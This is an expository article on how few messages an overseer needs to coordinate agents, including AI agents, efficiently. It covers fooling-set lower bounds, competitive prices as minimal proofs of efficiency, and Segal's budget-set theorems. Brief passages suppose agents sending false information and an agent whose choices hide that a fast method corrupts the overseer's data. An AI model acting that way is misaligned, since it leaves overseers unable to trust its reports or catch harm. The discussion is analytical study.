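# How Little an Overseer Must Communicate to Steer Many AI Agents Correctly

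## What does it mean to steer many agents with few messages?

The economic theory of communication studies how much people, firms or machines must tell one another to carry out a good joint plan. The problem arises wherever those who act on a plan know things that whoever sets the goal does not. A head office divides a budget among its divisions without seeing their workshops, and a person who hands a project to several AI agents does not see everything each of them has found. Here, the overseer is whoever sets the goal and sends signals to the agents, without knowing all that they know. An agent is a human or AI that makes decisions using its own information and the signals it receives. Economists and computer scientists, who at first worked independently, have proved upper and lower bounds on the message length required for many goals. Most of their work concerns people and firms.

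The problem goes back to a dispute over central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) objected to theorists who began with all the facts about resources and preferences in one place. With those facts, he argued, finding the best plan is only a matter of logic, but no single mind ever has them. They exist in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces, such as a half-idle machine, a skill that could be better used elsewhere, or surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Much of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. It also can't reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the particular decision.

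Later writers often describe this as a problem of volume, whereas Hayek put more emphasis on speed and form. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, describe Hayek's local knowledge as "too enormous to be communicated to a central planner". Volume is still a real obstacle. Nisan and Segal point out that a bidder for 30 different items would have to name more than a billion numbers to report a value for every possible bundle.

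Hayek thought the "man on the spot" knows his own surroundings but still needs enough information from elsewhere to fit his decisions to everyone else's. Hayek believed this could be very little. The man only needs to know how scarce each thing has become, which he can learn from its price. When tin is short, for example, a higher price leads its users to save tin even if they don't know the cause of the shortage. Hayek argued for this view but did not prove it. He compared prices only with central planning, and left open whether some other arrangement could coordinate people as well with less communication.

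### Terms and measures

Comparing arrangements in general requires a definition that covers them all, which Leonid Hurwicz supplied in 1960. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), which explains the economics award he later shared, gives his definition of a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a "message center", and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

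Each agent starts with private information, which neither the overseer nor the other agents have. In the simplest models, this is the agent's valuation, the number it attaches to each possible outcome. A state is a full list of the agents' valuations. A plan is efficient if no other feasible plan would make one agent better off without making another worse off. When values can be added across agents, the efficient plan is the one with the highest total. A protocol specifies who sends which messages, when they send them, and which outcome follows. The message space is the set of all messages a protocol may use, with a back-and-forth exchange counted as one long message.

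Computer scientists measure the size of a message space in bits. A procedure that must be able to send any one of M messages needs log₂ M bits, so sending one of four possible messages takes 2 bits and sending one of a thousand takes about 10. They usually count bits for the worst case, the state in which the exchange runs longest. Economists have more often let agents send real numbers, such as exact prices or quantities, and counted how many numbers they send. A sender could lower this count by packing several numbers into one, for example by interleaving their digits. Nisan and Segal rule this out by measuring messages so that a small transmission error cannot drastically change the meaning.

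### One object, two agents

*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A single object must go to one of two agents. Agent 1 values it at v₁ and agent 2 at v₂. Each valuation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each agent knows only its own. The goal is efficiency, which means giving the object to the agent with the higher valuation, or to either agent in a tie. The table shows the right recipient in each of the sixteen possible states (v₁, v₂).

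| | v₂ = 0 | v₂ = 1 | v₂ = 2 | v₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v₁ = 0** | either | agent 2 | agent 2 | agent 2 |
| **v₁ = 1** | agent 1 | either | agent 2 | agent 2 |
| **v₁ = 2** | agent 1 | agent 1 | either | agent 2 |
| **v₁ = 3** | agent 1 | agent 1 | agent 1 | either |

The obvious procedure is full reporting, in which each of the two agents uses 2 bits to state which of four valuations it has, for a total of 4 bits. One-sided reporting takes 3 bits. Agent 1 announces its valuation with 2 bits, then agent 2 compares it with its own and names the recipient with 1 bit.

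An ascending auction also takes up to 3 bits. The price starts at 0 and the agents take turns, starting with agent 2. Each answers "raise" if its valuation exceeds the current price and "stop" otherwise. If agent 2 values the object at 0, the auction ends after one bit. If all sixteen states are equally likely, the auction takes 2.125 bits on average, and this could fall close to 1 if low valuations were very common.

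Bisection never needs more than 2 bits. Agent 1 sends "low" if its valuation is 0 or 1 and "high" if it is 2 or 3. Agent 2 then names the recipient. After "low", it takes the object unless its own valuation is 0; after "high", it takes the object only if its own valuation is 3. If agent 1 sends "low" and agent 2's valuation is 1, agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1's valuation is 0 or 1, but taking the object is right in both cases. The procedure is short because agent 1 leaves out a distinction that would not change the decision.

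To determine whether a cleverer procedure could manage with 1 bit, the proof is based on which states lead to the same exchange of messages, because trying procedures one by one would not settle the question in larger problems. Bisection has four possible exchanges. In the next table, A stands for "low" followed by "agent 1", B for "low" and "agent 2", C for "high" and "agent 1", and D for "high" and "agent 2".

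| | v₂ = 0 | v₂ = 1 | v₂ = 2 | v₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v₁ = 0** | A | B | B | B |
| **v₁ = 1** | A | B | B | B |
| **v₁ = 2** | C | C | C | D |
| **v₁ = 3** | C | C | C | D |

Each letter fills a block made of some rows crossed with some columns. Any protocol produces such blocks, because agent 1 chooses its messages from its own valuation and the earlier messages, so each one rules out whole rows. Agent 2's messages likewise rule out whole columns. Computer scientists call the resulting block a rectangle, even if its rows or columns are not adjacent. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) give a "mix and match" test: if two states lead to the same messages, so do both states made by pairing agent 1's valuation from one with agent 2's valuation from the other. For the protocol to be correct, each rectangle must have one recipient who is right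 in every state it covers.

On the diagonal, the two valuations are equal. If the states (0, 0) and (3, 3) led to the same messages, then by mix and match (0, 3) and (3, 0) would lead to them too, and the object would go to the same agent in all four states. But the object must go to agent 2 in (0, 3) and to agent 1 in (3, 0). The same contradiction follows for any two states on the diagonal, so the four diagonal states need four different messages, and one bit provides only two. The minimum is therefore 2 bits, which bisection achieves. A set of states in which no two can share a message is called a fooling set, and its size is a lower bound on the size of the message space.

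The argument also applies to finer scales. With 1,024 possible valuations, the diagonal has 1,024 states, so the minimum is 10 bits, compared with 20 for full reporting. A longer bisection achieves this minimum. Agent 1 uses 9 bits to identify the pair of neighbouring values containing its valuation, and agent 2 names the recipient with 1 more bit. The reduction is modest here, since 10 bits is still as much as one agent's complete report.

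If valuations can be any number between 0 and 1, the diagonal has infinitely many states and no finite number of bits is enough. If the agents can send real numbers, they need only one, since agent 1 can state its valuation exactly and agent 2 can answer with a bit. Segal shows that if the recipient's valuation may fall short of the other agent's by up to ε, the agents need roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.01, 7 or 8 bits are enough.

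### Proving a plan right

The fooling set limits more than conversations between the agents. Imagine an announcer who already knows both valuations and must convince an ignorant outsider that a proposed allocation is right. The announcer publishes one message, and each agent accepts or rejects it on the strength of its own valuation alone. If both accept, the outsider can rely on the allocation. This is verification. The message might be: "The object goes to agent 2; agent 1 values it at 1 or less, and agent 2 at 1 or more." Each agent checks the half that concerns it, and the states in which both accept are exactly block B. (The number 1 works here as a price, at which agent 2 is willing to buy and agent 1 is willing not to.)

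No real overseer is all-knowing, and Segal calls verification protocols "patently unrealistic". They are still useful for proving lower bounds. Verification never requires more communication than conversation, because the announcer could always read out the whole exchange and let each agent confirm its own lines. Any lower bound on the communication needed for verification therefore also holds for every actual procedure.

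In Segal's example, proving that a plan is good and finding the plan each take 2 bits, but in other problems the two amounts can differ greatly. Suppose two agents each hold a string of 1,024 binary digits, and the strings differ. An announcer can prove this in 11 bits by naming a position where they differ and which agent has the 1 there. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* proves that without an announcer, the agents need at least 1,024 bits to find out whether their strings are equal, if they use a fixed procedure that never errs. So even when a few bits are enough to prove that a plan is good, finding the plan may take many more.

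These figures count all the bits exchanged, including the agents' reports. Under full reporting, the agents send the overseer 4 bits, and the overseer can then name the recipient with 1. So the overseer can send fewer than 2 bits, even though the whole exchange requires at least 2. The 2-bit minimum applies to the overseer's announcement alone only when the announcement has to carry the whole proof, as in verification.

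### From economic agents to overseen agents

The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, connects a buyer's valuation to the goal that an overseer wants others to serve. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) applies this to an organisation in which the payoff function expresses the head's preferences and the managers of subunits observe local facts that the head does not.

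In such a team, a valuation is an agent's local estimate of what an outcome is worth to the common goal. For example, the object might be an hour on a scarce computer, and the two agents might be programs working on separate parts of the overseer's project. Then v₁ and v₂ measure how far the hour would advance each part, and the efficient allocation is the one the overseer would choose if it knew both numbers.

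This translation works only if the goal splits into parts that each agent can evaluate using its own information. In Groves's main model, the head's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs, and each subunit's share depends only on its own manager's decision, the head's decision and local facts. If agent 2 knew something that changed the value of giving agent 1 the computer hour, agent 1 could no longer work out v₁ from its own information, and the sixteen-state table would not describe the problem correctly.

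*Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models how well a few messages can serve a team. It treats the managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise expected output over channels of limited capacity. One resource manager knows the supply of a scarce input and divides it among many enterprises, each of which knows two random quantities in its own production function. The resource manager sends out a price that reflects the supply, and each enterprise replies with one number, its demand. This single round gives the same expected output as one in which the enterprises report everything they know to the resource manager. It does worse than complete communication among all the managers, but the loss stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises there are, while the gain from communicating keeps growing with their number. The proof depends on quadratic production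 functions and independent random quantities. The price is also not a full instruction, because enterprises that simply maximised profit at one common price would not make the best decisions for the team.

Knowledge is also scattered across teams of language models. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes agents that share a task but hold different private information and often cannot pass all of it on. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from coding, where a main agent may have inspected the state of the code, earlier failures and tool output that another agent has not seen. Both papers point out that a message can contain everything the receiver needs and still fail because the receiver cannot turn it into the right action. The classical theorems count bits and assume that agents read and apply each message without mistakes.

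In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages agents with different initial beliefs exchange before their estimates of some quantity nearly agree, with high probability. For two agents and one task, the number that Nayebi proves sufficient grows in proportion to the number of states the task can be in. Correct action can require much less than agreement. For example, after a bisection, agent 1 still has only a rough idea of agent 2's valuation, but the object goes to the right agent.

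When agents have their own ends, economists measure efficiency by those ends rather than the overseer's. Hayek described such ends as ones "whose relative importance only these individuals know". If the two programs wanted the computer hour for purposes the overseer rejects, bisection would still give it to the program that wanted it more, or to either one in a tie. That allocation would be provably efficient, but the overseer would have no reason to welcome it.

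It is also harder to assume that agents are honest when they have separate goals. Segal first assumes that agents follow their prescribed strategies, noting that they "could well be computers who follow their programs". Nisan and Segal start from the same assumption, so their lower bounds hold even when every agent is truthful. But Groves points out that a subunit manager who cares only about the subunit's own payoff may gain by sending the head false information. Rules that remove this incentive can require more communication.

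## What is the smallest message that settles an efficient division of resources?

In the last section's example, only one agent could have the object, but agents can split most resources and usually need several kinds at once. Economists have studied this as a problem of N agents sharing fixed amounts of L divisible goods, such as processor time and memory. A division gives each agent a bundle, meaning an amount of every good. As before, a division is efficient if no agent can gain without another losing.

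Each agent's private information is its ranking of the possible bundles. This ranking can be enormously complex, because the rate at which an agent is willing to exchange one good for another may differ at every bundle. Tierney (2021) points out in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* that agents could not report such preferences in finite time. In the 1970s, however, the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed that a short message is enough to prove a division efficient. In the version that Segal proves, the smallest such message for N agents and L goods contains exactly N(L − 1) real numbers, which is the size of a message that announces competitive prices together with the division.

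The theorem assumes that preferences are convex, so an agent that is indifferent between two bundles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. It also assumes that preferences are smooth, meaning that at every bundle an agent has a single rate at which it would trade a little of one good for a little of another. Every agent must also receive something. Without this rule, the overseer could reach an efficient division without any message by giving everything to one agent that always wants more.

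### Prices as a proof

An all-knowing announcer again sends a message for the agents to verify. The message lists a price for each good and a bundle for each agent. Every agent has a fixed endowment, a share of the totals that everyone knows. Its budget set contains all the bundles that cost no more than this endowment at the announced prices. The agent accepts if it likes nothing in its budget set better than the proposed bundle.

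If every agent accepts and the bundles add up to the totals, the message is a competitive equilibrium, also called a Walrasian equilibrium. Its prices are supporting prices, meaning that each agent would choose its part of the plan for itself at those prices.

If every agent accepts its bundle as the best it can afford at the given prices, the division is efficient. Suppose another division made one agent better off and nobody worse off. That agent's new bundle would have to cost more than its current one, or the agent would already have chosen it. Every other agent's new bundle would cost at least as much as its old one, because if it cost less, an agent that always wants more could have afforded something better. The new division would then cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both use up the same goods at the same prices.

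For example, suppose two agents share 12 hours of processor time and 12 gigabytes of memory, and each starts with 6 hours and 6 gigabytes. An agent with x hours and y gigabytes has Cobb-Douglas utility xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, so it spends the fraction a of its budget on hours whatever the prices are. Agent 1 has a = 2/3 and agent 2 has a = 1/3. If an hour and a gigabyte both cost 1, each agent has a budget of 12. Agent 1 buys 8 hours and 4 gigabytes, agent 2 buys 4 hours and 8 gigabytes, and nothing is left over.

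The announcer can convey all this with two numbers: the price of an hour, with the price of a gigabyte set at 1, and agent 1's 8 hours. Agent 1 can buy 4 gigabytes with the rest of its budget, and agent 2 gets the remaining hours and gigabytes. An outsider could not work out the division from the price alone. If a were 3/4 for agent 1 and 1/4 for agent 2, the price of an hour would still be 1, but agent 1 would get 9 hours.

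The same count works for N agents and L goods. Multiplying every price by the same factor leaves the budget sets unchanged, so the announcer can set one price at 1 and send the other L − 1. The last agent gets whatever remains, so the announcer lists bundles for only N − 1 agents. Each agent spends its whole budget, so L − 1 of the amounts in its bundle determine the last. The announcer therefore sends (L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1) numbers.

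| | General count | 1,000 agents, 10 goods | 1,000,000 agents, 10 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices, the same for everyone** | L − 1 | 9 | 9 |
| **Amounts in individual bundles** | (N − 1)(L − 1) | 8,991 | 8,999,991 |
| **Whole message** | N(L − 1) | 9,000 | 9,000,000 |

All agents receive the same prices in one broadcast, and its length does not depend on the number of agents. No agent has to read the whole message, but Segal shows that even with private channels, each must learn its own budget set and its own part of the plan. With 10 goods, that means 9 prices and 9 amounts. If only one bundle in its budget set is best, the agent can work out the amounts from the prices.

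When channels are private, someone must make sure the separate messages fit together. If agents can only exchange messages in pairs, some must relay prices to others, a result Segal credits to Thomas Marschak and Stefan Reichelstein.

The count also depends on the fixed endowments, which select one efficient division out of many. An announcer who had to be able to prove any efficient division would need NL − 1 numbers, or 9,999 for 1,000 agents and 10 goods.

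### Why no shorter message works

The proof that no other kind of message could be shorter starts by establishing what every successful message reveals. When each agent has some of every good, two agents who would exchange hours for memory at different rates could trade a little and both gain, so an efficient division of this kind needs equal rates. In the example, both agents would exchange one gigabyte for one hour.

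Now suppose agent 1 would accept the same message if its a were 3/4. With 8 hours and 4 gigabytes, it would then give up to 1.5 gigabytes for another hour, and agent 2 would trade an hour for slightly more than 1 gigabyte, so both agents would have accepted a division that they could improve. By the mix-and-match test from the last section, a message proves the division efficient only if every preference with which agent 1 would accept it has the same rates at the proposed bundle as every preference with which agent 2 would accept it. Any such message therefore also fixes the common rates, which are the supporting prices even if the announcer never mentions a price.

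The second half of the proof uses Cobb-Douglas economies as a fooling set. With L goods, agent i's utility is the product of its amounts xᵢₗ, each raised to a positive power αᵢₗ, and the powers add up to 1. At the prices pₗ, the power αᵢₗ equals the share of the agent's spending that goes to good l:

αᵢₗ = pₗxᵢₗ / (p₁xᵢ₁ + … + p_L xᵢ_L)

Anyone who knows the prices and the bundles can therefore calculate every α. Two Cobb-Douglas economies with different values of α thus cannot share a message. Each agent has L − 1 values of α that can vary freely, since their fixed sum determines the last one. The fooling set therefore has N(L − 1) dimensions, and the message space needs at least as many.

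The argument about equal rates needs the rule that every agent must receive something. A Cobb-Douglas agent gets no utility from a bundle that lacks one of the goods, so an efficient division gives each agent either some of every good or nothing. The rule excludes the second case, so every agent receives some of every good and the argument applies.

If an overseer knew in advance that all its agents had Cobb-Douglas preferences, prices would not shorten the message, because the agents could report their exponents directly, which also takes N(L − 1) numbers. Prices help when the agents may have any smooth, convex preferences. No finite report could describe such preferences in general, but the message with prices still takes only N(L − 1) numbers.

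Many divisions are efficient in this sense, because moving goods from one agent to another always hurts the agent who loses them. An overseer with a common goal may want the efficient division with the highest total value. If each further unit is worth less than the one before, a division reaches this total when an extra unit of any given good would add the same value whichever agent received it. The message then contains L prices, measured in units of the goal, and L amounts for each of N − 1 agents, or NL numbers. Valuations that are sums of terms αᵢₗ ln xᵢₗ, with any positive α, provide the matching fooling set. With 1,000 agents and 10 goods, the message contains 10,000 numbers, including 10 prices common to everyone.

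Kirman and Calsamiglia (1993), in *A Unique Informationally Efficient and Decentralized Mechanism with Fair Outcomes*, derive a lower bound of NL on message size for fair divisions of L goods among N agents. A fair division is efficient, and no agent prefers another's bundle. They study competitive equilibrium with equal incomes, where every agent could have bought what any other agent has. If endowments are private, the message for this equilibrium must contain L − 1 prices, the common income and L traded amounts for each of N − 1 agents, which also totals NL.

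### One number that hides many

The count of real numbers in a message is a poor measure of its size if a sender can interleave the digits of 9,000 numbers into one. Interleaving 0.37 and 0.82, for example, gives 0.3872. An error of only 0.01 can change this to 0.3972, and the receiver then reads the second number as 0.92 instead of 0.82. With 9,000 interleaved numbers, the first digit of the last number is in the 9,000th decimal place, so the receiver learns nothing about that number unless the channel is accurate to that place.

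Mount and Reiter ruled out such tricks by requiring continuity. Near any state, it must be possible to choose acceptable messages that change gradually as the state changes. Interleaving fails this test. When the first of the two numbers rises from just under 0.3 to 0.3, its digits switch from 0.2999… to 0.3000…, and the combined number jumps by about 0.09.

Walker (1977), in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational size and found that Mount and Reiter's theorem holds under some but not others. It does hold under the intuitively appealing definition that Walker argued is the best.

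Continuity also excludes some sensible procedures, such as the last section's one-number procedure for a single object, in which agent 1 states its exact valuation and agent 2 names the recipient. The recipient changes abruptly where the valuations are equal, so the procedure is not continuous. Segal notes that a continuous procedure would need two real numbers, as many as full reporting, and thinks this overstates the communication needed. Tierney defends a continuity requirement, arguing that without one, a message of finitely many numbers may depend on preferences in an "infinitely convoluted" way, which replaces one kind of complexity with another.

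Nisan and Segal allow discontinuous procedures and measure the distance between messages by their meanings. The meaning of a message is the set of states in which all agents accept it. The distance between two messages is the Hausdorff distance between their sets, which is the largest distance from a state in either set to the nearest state in the other.

For the single object, the messages "agent 2 gets it at a price of 0.50" and "agent 2 gets it at a price of 0.51" are 0.01 apart. The interleaved codes 0.3872 and 0.3972 also differ by 0.01, but their meanings are 0.1 apart. The dimension of the message space depends on the distances between meanings, so a sender cannot reduce it by relabelling the messages. Any code in which small errors cause only proportionately small changes in meaning needs at least as many real numbers as the message space has dimensions.

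Without continuity, the proof needs a slightly stronger restriction on one-sided divisions. Otherwise, an overseer could get arbitrarily close to efficiency without any communication by giving nearly everything to one agent and token amounts to the rest. *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* (Segal, 2005) therefore requires every agent to receive at least a fixed minimum. With that minimum, two Cobb-Douglas economies that are far apart also need messages that are far apart in meaning, and the lower bound of N(L − 1) holds again.

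### From real numbers to bits

No physical channel can carry exact real numbers, so the announcer has to round them. As with the single object, one number between 0 and 1 takes about log₂(1/ε) bits at a precision of ε, so d such numbers take about d·log₂(1/ε) bits. Rounding is useful only if a slightly wrong message leads to an only slightly worse plan.

Nisan and Segal prove that about d·log₂(1/ε) bits are enough when the goal is the highest total value and a small loss is acceptable. They lay a grid over the d-dimensional message space so that every message is close in meaning to some grid point. The announcer sends a nearby grid point instead of the exact message. The plan for that point is right for some state close to the true one, so it loses little value in the true state. The grid has roughly (1/ε)ᵈ points, so identifying one takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits. This formula describes how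 the number of bits grows as ε shrinks. It leaves out a smaller number of bits that depends on the problem, for example on how sensitive the values are to errors.

At a precision of 1/1,024, each number takes 10 bits. The full message for 1,000 agents and 10 goods is then about 90,000 bits, of which only 90 are the broadcast prices. Halving the error adds one bit per number, which makes the full message 9,000 bits longer, including 9 more bits in the broadcast.

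Hurwicz and Marschak (2003), in *Comparing finite mechanisms*, confirm that the number of dimensions still matters after rounding. They compare rounded versions of two procedures that lead to the same action but use message spaces of different dimension. Once the rounding is fine enough, the procedure with more dimensions makes larger errors unless it uses more messages. They also find that the extra communication required by full reporting grows without limit as the agents' private information gains dimensions.

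### Is the price message the only one this short?

The N(L − 1) theorem leaves open whether some quite different procedure could match the competitive one. Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, proves that none can under four conditions. Among procedures for exchange economies in which each agent responds on its own information, the competitive process is the only one that

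- achieves efficient divisions,
- gives each agent a bundle that it likes at least as much as its endowment,
- satisfies certain regularity conditions,
- and has a message space of the smallest dimension that the other three conditions allow.

The second condition rules out many price rules whose messages are just as short. Suppose the announcer calculates budgets from an invented starting division instead of from what the agents actually own. The resulting equilibrium is still efficient and its message still has N(L − 1) numbers, but an agent may end up worse off than with its own endowment. A firm trading in a market would refuse such a deal. An overseer who owns all the resources can impose it, and so has many such rules to choose from.

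Jordan's theorem also compares only procedures of the minimum size, so it does not rule out a slightly longer message that has nothing to do with prices. The argument about equal exchange rates does rule one out when preferences are smooth and convex, because it applies to messages of any length.

According to *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004), competitive prices also use the smallest message space in convex economies with production, where agents can turn some goods into others.

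### How much depends on the assumptions?

Preferences may not be smooth when an agent needs goods in fixed proportions. In Segal's example, two agents split 2 units of each of two goods equally, so each has 1 unit of each. If agent 1 can gain only by getting more of both goods, any division it prefers must leave agent 2 with less of both, so the current division is efficient. This proof uses no prices. When preferences have such kinks, a competitive equilibrium is still one of the least revealing messages, but it is no longer the only kind.

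Convexity guarantees that a competitive equilibrium exists, but the bookkeeping proof that such an equilibrium is efficient does not use it. Suppose two agents share 100 processor hours, and each has a job worth 60 to the common goal if it gets at least 60 hours and nothing otherwise. The best plan is to run one of the jobs. But at any positive price per hour, each agent asks for either 60 hours or none, so their requests total 0, 60 or 120. At a price of zero, each asks for at least 60, so the total is at least 120. No single price makes their requests add up to 100.

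The required message can also become much longer. Nisan and Segal discuss a model by Calsamiglia in which two agents divide one good and can pay each other. If both agents value each further unit less than the last, one price per unit supports the efficient split. In Calsamiglia's model, agent 1 values units this way, but agent 2 values each further unit more than the last. Agent 2's valuation can then exactly mirror agent 1's, so that every split has the same total value. No two of these mirrored pairs can share a message, and describing all of them takes infinitely many dimensions.

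Even so, an overseer who accepts a small loss can manage. Nisan and Segal divide the good into small equal units and have the agents report rounded valuations. If the valuations satisfy a mild smoothness condition, the number of bits grows only as a power of 1/ε. An infinite dimension therefore does not have to mean that a nearly efficient plan is out of reach. (Indivisible goods are another matter, since the message can grow exponentially with the number of items.)

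Short price messages can still settle an efficient division in some non-convex economies. *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms* (2004) examines production with increasing returns, where larger output lowers the cost per unit. Setting prices equal to marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, uses the smallest message space in economies where the resulting equilibria are efficient. In others, the equilibrium may be inefficient, so these prices don't guarantee an efficient division.

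The theorem's most important limitation is that it counts only the communication needed to check a plan. A real overseer must also find the prices. In principle, the overseer could go through every possible message and ask all N agents to accept or reject each one. Segal uses this procedure to show that if checking takes b bits, finding takes at most N·2ᵇ bits. For the 90,000-bit message, this bound is far too large to be useful.

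Finding the prices can be much easier when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces the demand for another. Segal notes that the overseer can then raise the prices of goods in excess demand and lower those of goods in excess supply, and the prices quickly approach an equilibrium. Convexity alone does not guarantee this.

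## Which goals can be conveyed through prices or constraints?

The results on dividing goods cover only one goal, efficiency, and mostly goods that agents can split. An overseer may have another goal, such as assigning tasks so that no agent envies another's, and the options may be whole jobs with no price per unit. Segal extended the theory to these cases by replacing prices with budget sets, which need not involve money.

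As in a competitive equilibrium, a message consists of a plan x and a budget set Bᵢ for each agent i, and the agent accepts if it prefers nothing in Bᵢ to x. But the set can be defined by a list of permitted options or a limit on memory use, as well as by prices.

Let Rᵢ be agent i's ranking of the possible plans, and let the state R consist of all the agents' rankings. Write L(x, Rᵢ) for the set of plans that agent i likes no better than x. Agent i accepts exactly when Bᵢ ⊆ L(x, Rᵢ). A goal F assigns to each state R the set F(R) of plans that are right in that state. A message proves x right if x belongs to F(R) in every state in which all the agents accept.

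The overseer learns more from a larger budget set, because the agent has to confirm that it prefers the plan to more alternatives. If the set contains only the plan x, the agent always accepts and the overseer learns nothing.

### Which goals can budget sets prove?

Suppose x is right in some state, and the agents' rankings then change so that x only moves up. Every option that an agent liked no better than x before, it still likes no better. A goal is monotonic if x is always still right after such a change:

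If x ∈ F(R) and L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every agent i, then x ∈ F(R′).

Segal's first theorem is that budget sets can prove every right plan in every state if and only if the goal is monotonic. To see why monotonicity is enough, take a plan x that is right in state R and give each agent i the largest budget set with which it would accept x, L(x, Rᵢ). If the agents also accept x with these budget sets in another state R′, then every plan an agent ranked no higher than x in R is still ranked no higher than x in R′, so by monotonicity x is still right.

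Monotonicity is also necessary. If the agents accept some budget sets in R, and x only moves up in their rankings from R to R′, they accept the same sets in R′. So the message can prove that x is right in R only if x is also right in R′.

### Goals that oppose or ignore the agents' valuations

Giving an object to the agent who values it least is not a monotonic goal. In the two-agent example with valuations from 0 to 3, suppose agent 1 values the object at 2 and agent 2 values it at 1, so agent 2 should get it. If both agents accept this allocation given some budget sets, they would still accept it with the same budget sets if agent 1's valuation fell to 0 and agent 2's rose to 3, because agent 1 would want the object less and agent 2 would want it more. But the goal would then require giving the object to agent 1.

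Honest agents can still reach this goal with the same 2 bits of communication, by running the bisection procedure and giving the object to the agent it does not select. But the overseer can't treat an agent's willingness to take the object as evidence that the agent should have it.

Equalising payoffs fails for a similar reason. Suppose the agent who values an object more should get it and pay the other enough to leave both equally well off. A winner who values the object at 8 pays 4. If it valued the object at 10, it would gain even more from this deal and accept the same message, although it should then pay 5. Honest agents could prove the payment right by confirming a statement about their valuations, such as "agent 1 values the object at exactly 8, and agent 2 at 8 or less".

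The problem disappears if the overseer learns from another source that the higher valuation is 8. The payment is then 4 in every state that remains possible, and the goal is monotonic. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, proves a related result for group decisions among self-interested agents. No single procedure can meet four requirements in every state: the best decision is made, payments add up to zero, nobody ends up worse off, and honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. If the overseer knows the exact total gain from the best decision, it can choose a procedure that meets all four, and the only such procedures divide the gain equally. The goal becomes unreachable again if one procedure must cover states with different totals.

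Segal suggests that price messages can prove a plan right only if the overseer's goal is in some way "congruent" with the agents' own preferences. A goal that doesn't depend on private information is a trivial exception, because the same plan is right in every state and the overseer can order it without proving anything.

A goal is difficult to convey through prices or constraints when it depends on something an agent knows but does not care about. Suppose an agent values only speed and knows that the faster of two methods will corrupt the overseer's data. It would make the same choice from any budget set if the faster method were harmless, so the overseer cannot learn of the danger from its choices. The overseer has to ask about the data directly or change what the agent values. An overseer who writes the agents' programs may be able to change their values. For example, if the goal is to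 give an object to the agent who values it least, the overseer can make each program rank outcomes by the opposite of its original valuation, which turns the goal into an ordinary efficiency problem.

Even in a team, the agents' valuations may not measure what an outcome is worth to the common goal. If they do not, the overseer cannot detect the mistake from the agents' replies to budget sets.

### When every proof reveals budget sets

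Monotonicity guarantees that a proof with budget sets exists, but some other proof might reveal less. Segal gives an example with one agent and three options, in which an option is right unless the agent likes it less than both of the others.

This goal is monotonic. If the agent likes option 1 at least as much as option 2, the budget set {1, 2} proves option 1 right, and {1, 3} does so if the agent likes option 1 at least as much as option 3. But the agent could also prove option 1 right by confirming that it is not the worst, which would not reveal a budget set that proves it. The agent would confirm this with valuations of (5, 3, 9), where option 1 beats option 2, and with (5, 9, 3), where option 1 beats option 3. The only budget set from which the agent would choose option 1 in both cases is {1}, but it would also choose option 1 from {1} with valuations of (5, 9, 9), where option 1 is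 the worst.

A stronger condition excludes such goals. Let mᵢ be the set of rankings with which agent i accepts a message m, and let Cᵢ contain the options that the agent likes no better than x under every one of those rankings:

Cᵢ = ⋂ L(x, Rᵢ), taken over all Rᵢ in mᵢ.

A goal is intersection-monotonic if the following holds for every message m and every plan x that is right in all the states in which the agents accept m:

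If Cᵢ ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every agent i, then x ∈ F(R′).

When m fits only one state, this is ordinary monotonicity. The stronger condition also covers messages that leave many states open.

Segal's second theorem is that a goal is intersection-monotonic if and only if every message that proves a plan right also reveals budget sets that prove it right. If the goal is intersection-monotonic, the message reveals the sets Cᵢ. An agent that accepts m also accepts x from Cᵢ, because it likes nothing in Cᵢ better than x. The agents may also accept x from these sets in states where they don't all accept m, but intersection-monotonicity guarantees that x is right there too. Conversely, suppose a message reveals budget sets Bᵢ that prove x right. The agents accept x from these sets in every state that fits the message, so each Bᵢ lies inside Cᵢ. In any state where the agents would accept x from the sets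 Cᵢ, they would also accept it from the smaller sets Bᵢ, so x is right there.

Bisection illustrates this theorem. Nobody in the procedure mentions a price, but its four possible exchanges reveal supporting prices of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The theorem holds for honest agents, so prices must be revealed even when agents need no incentive to be honest. Nisan and Segal had already proved this for plans with the highest total value. Segal conjectures that markets and firms would still be recognisable in a world where everyone was honest. A supporting price does not make agents honest. For example, if agent 1 must pay its announced valuation for the object, it has a reason to announce a lower one.

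### Goals that pass the stronger test

Segal describes a large class of intersection-monotonic goals by specifying, for each plan, which alternatives each group of agents may propose instead. A plan is right if no group may propose an alternative that all its members strictly prefer.

| Goal | Who may object | What they may propose |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | All agents together | Any feasible plan |
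| **Efficiency to within ε** | All agents together | Any feasible plan, if they give up ε in total |
| **Stable matching** | Any group | Ending matches and forming new ones among its members |
| **The core** | Any group | Anything it can achieve with its own resources |
| **Absence of envy** | Any single agent | Having another agent's part of the plan |

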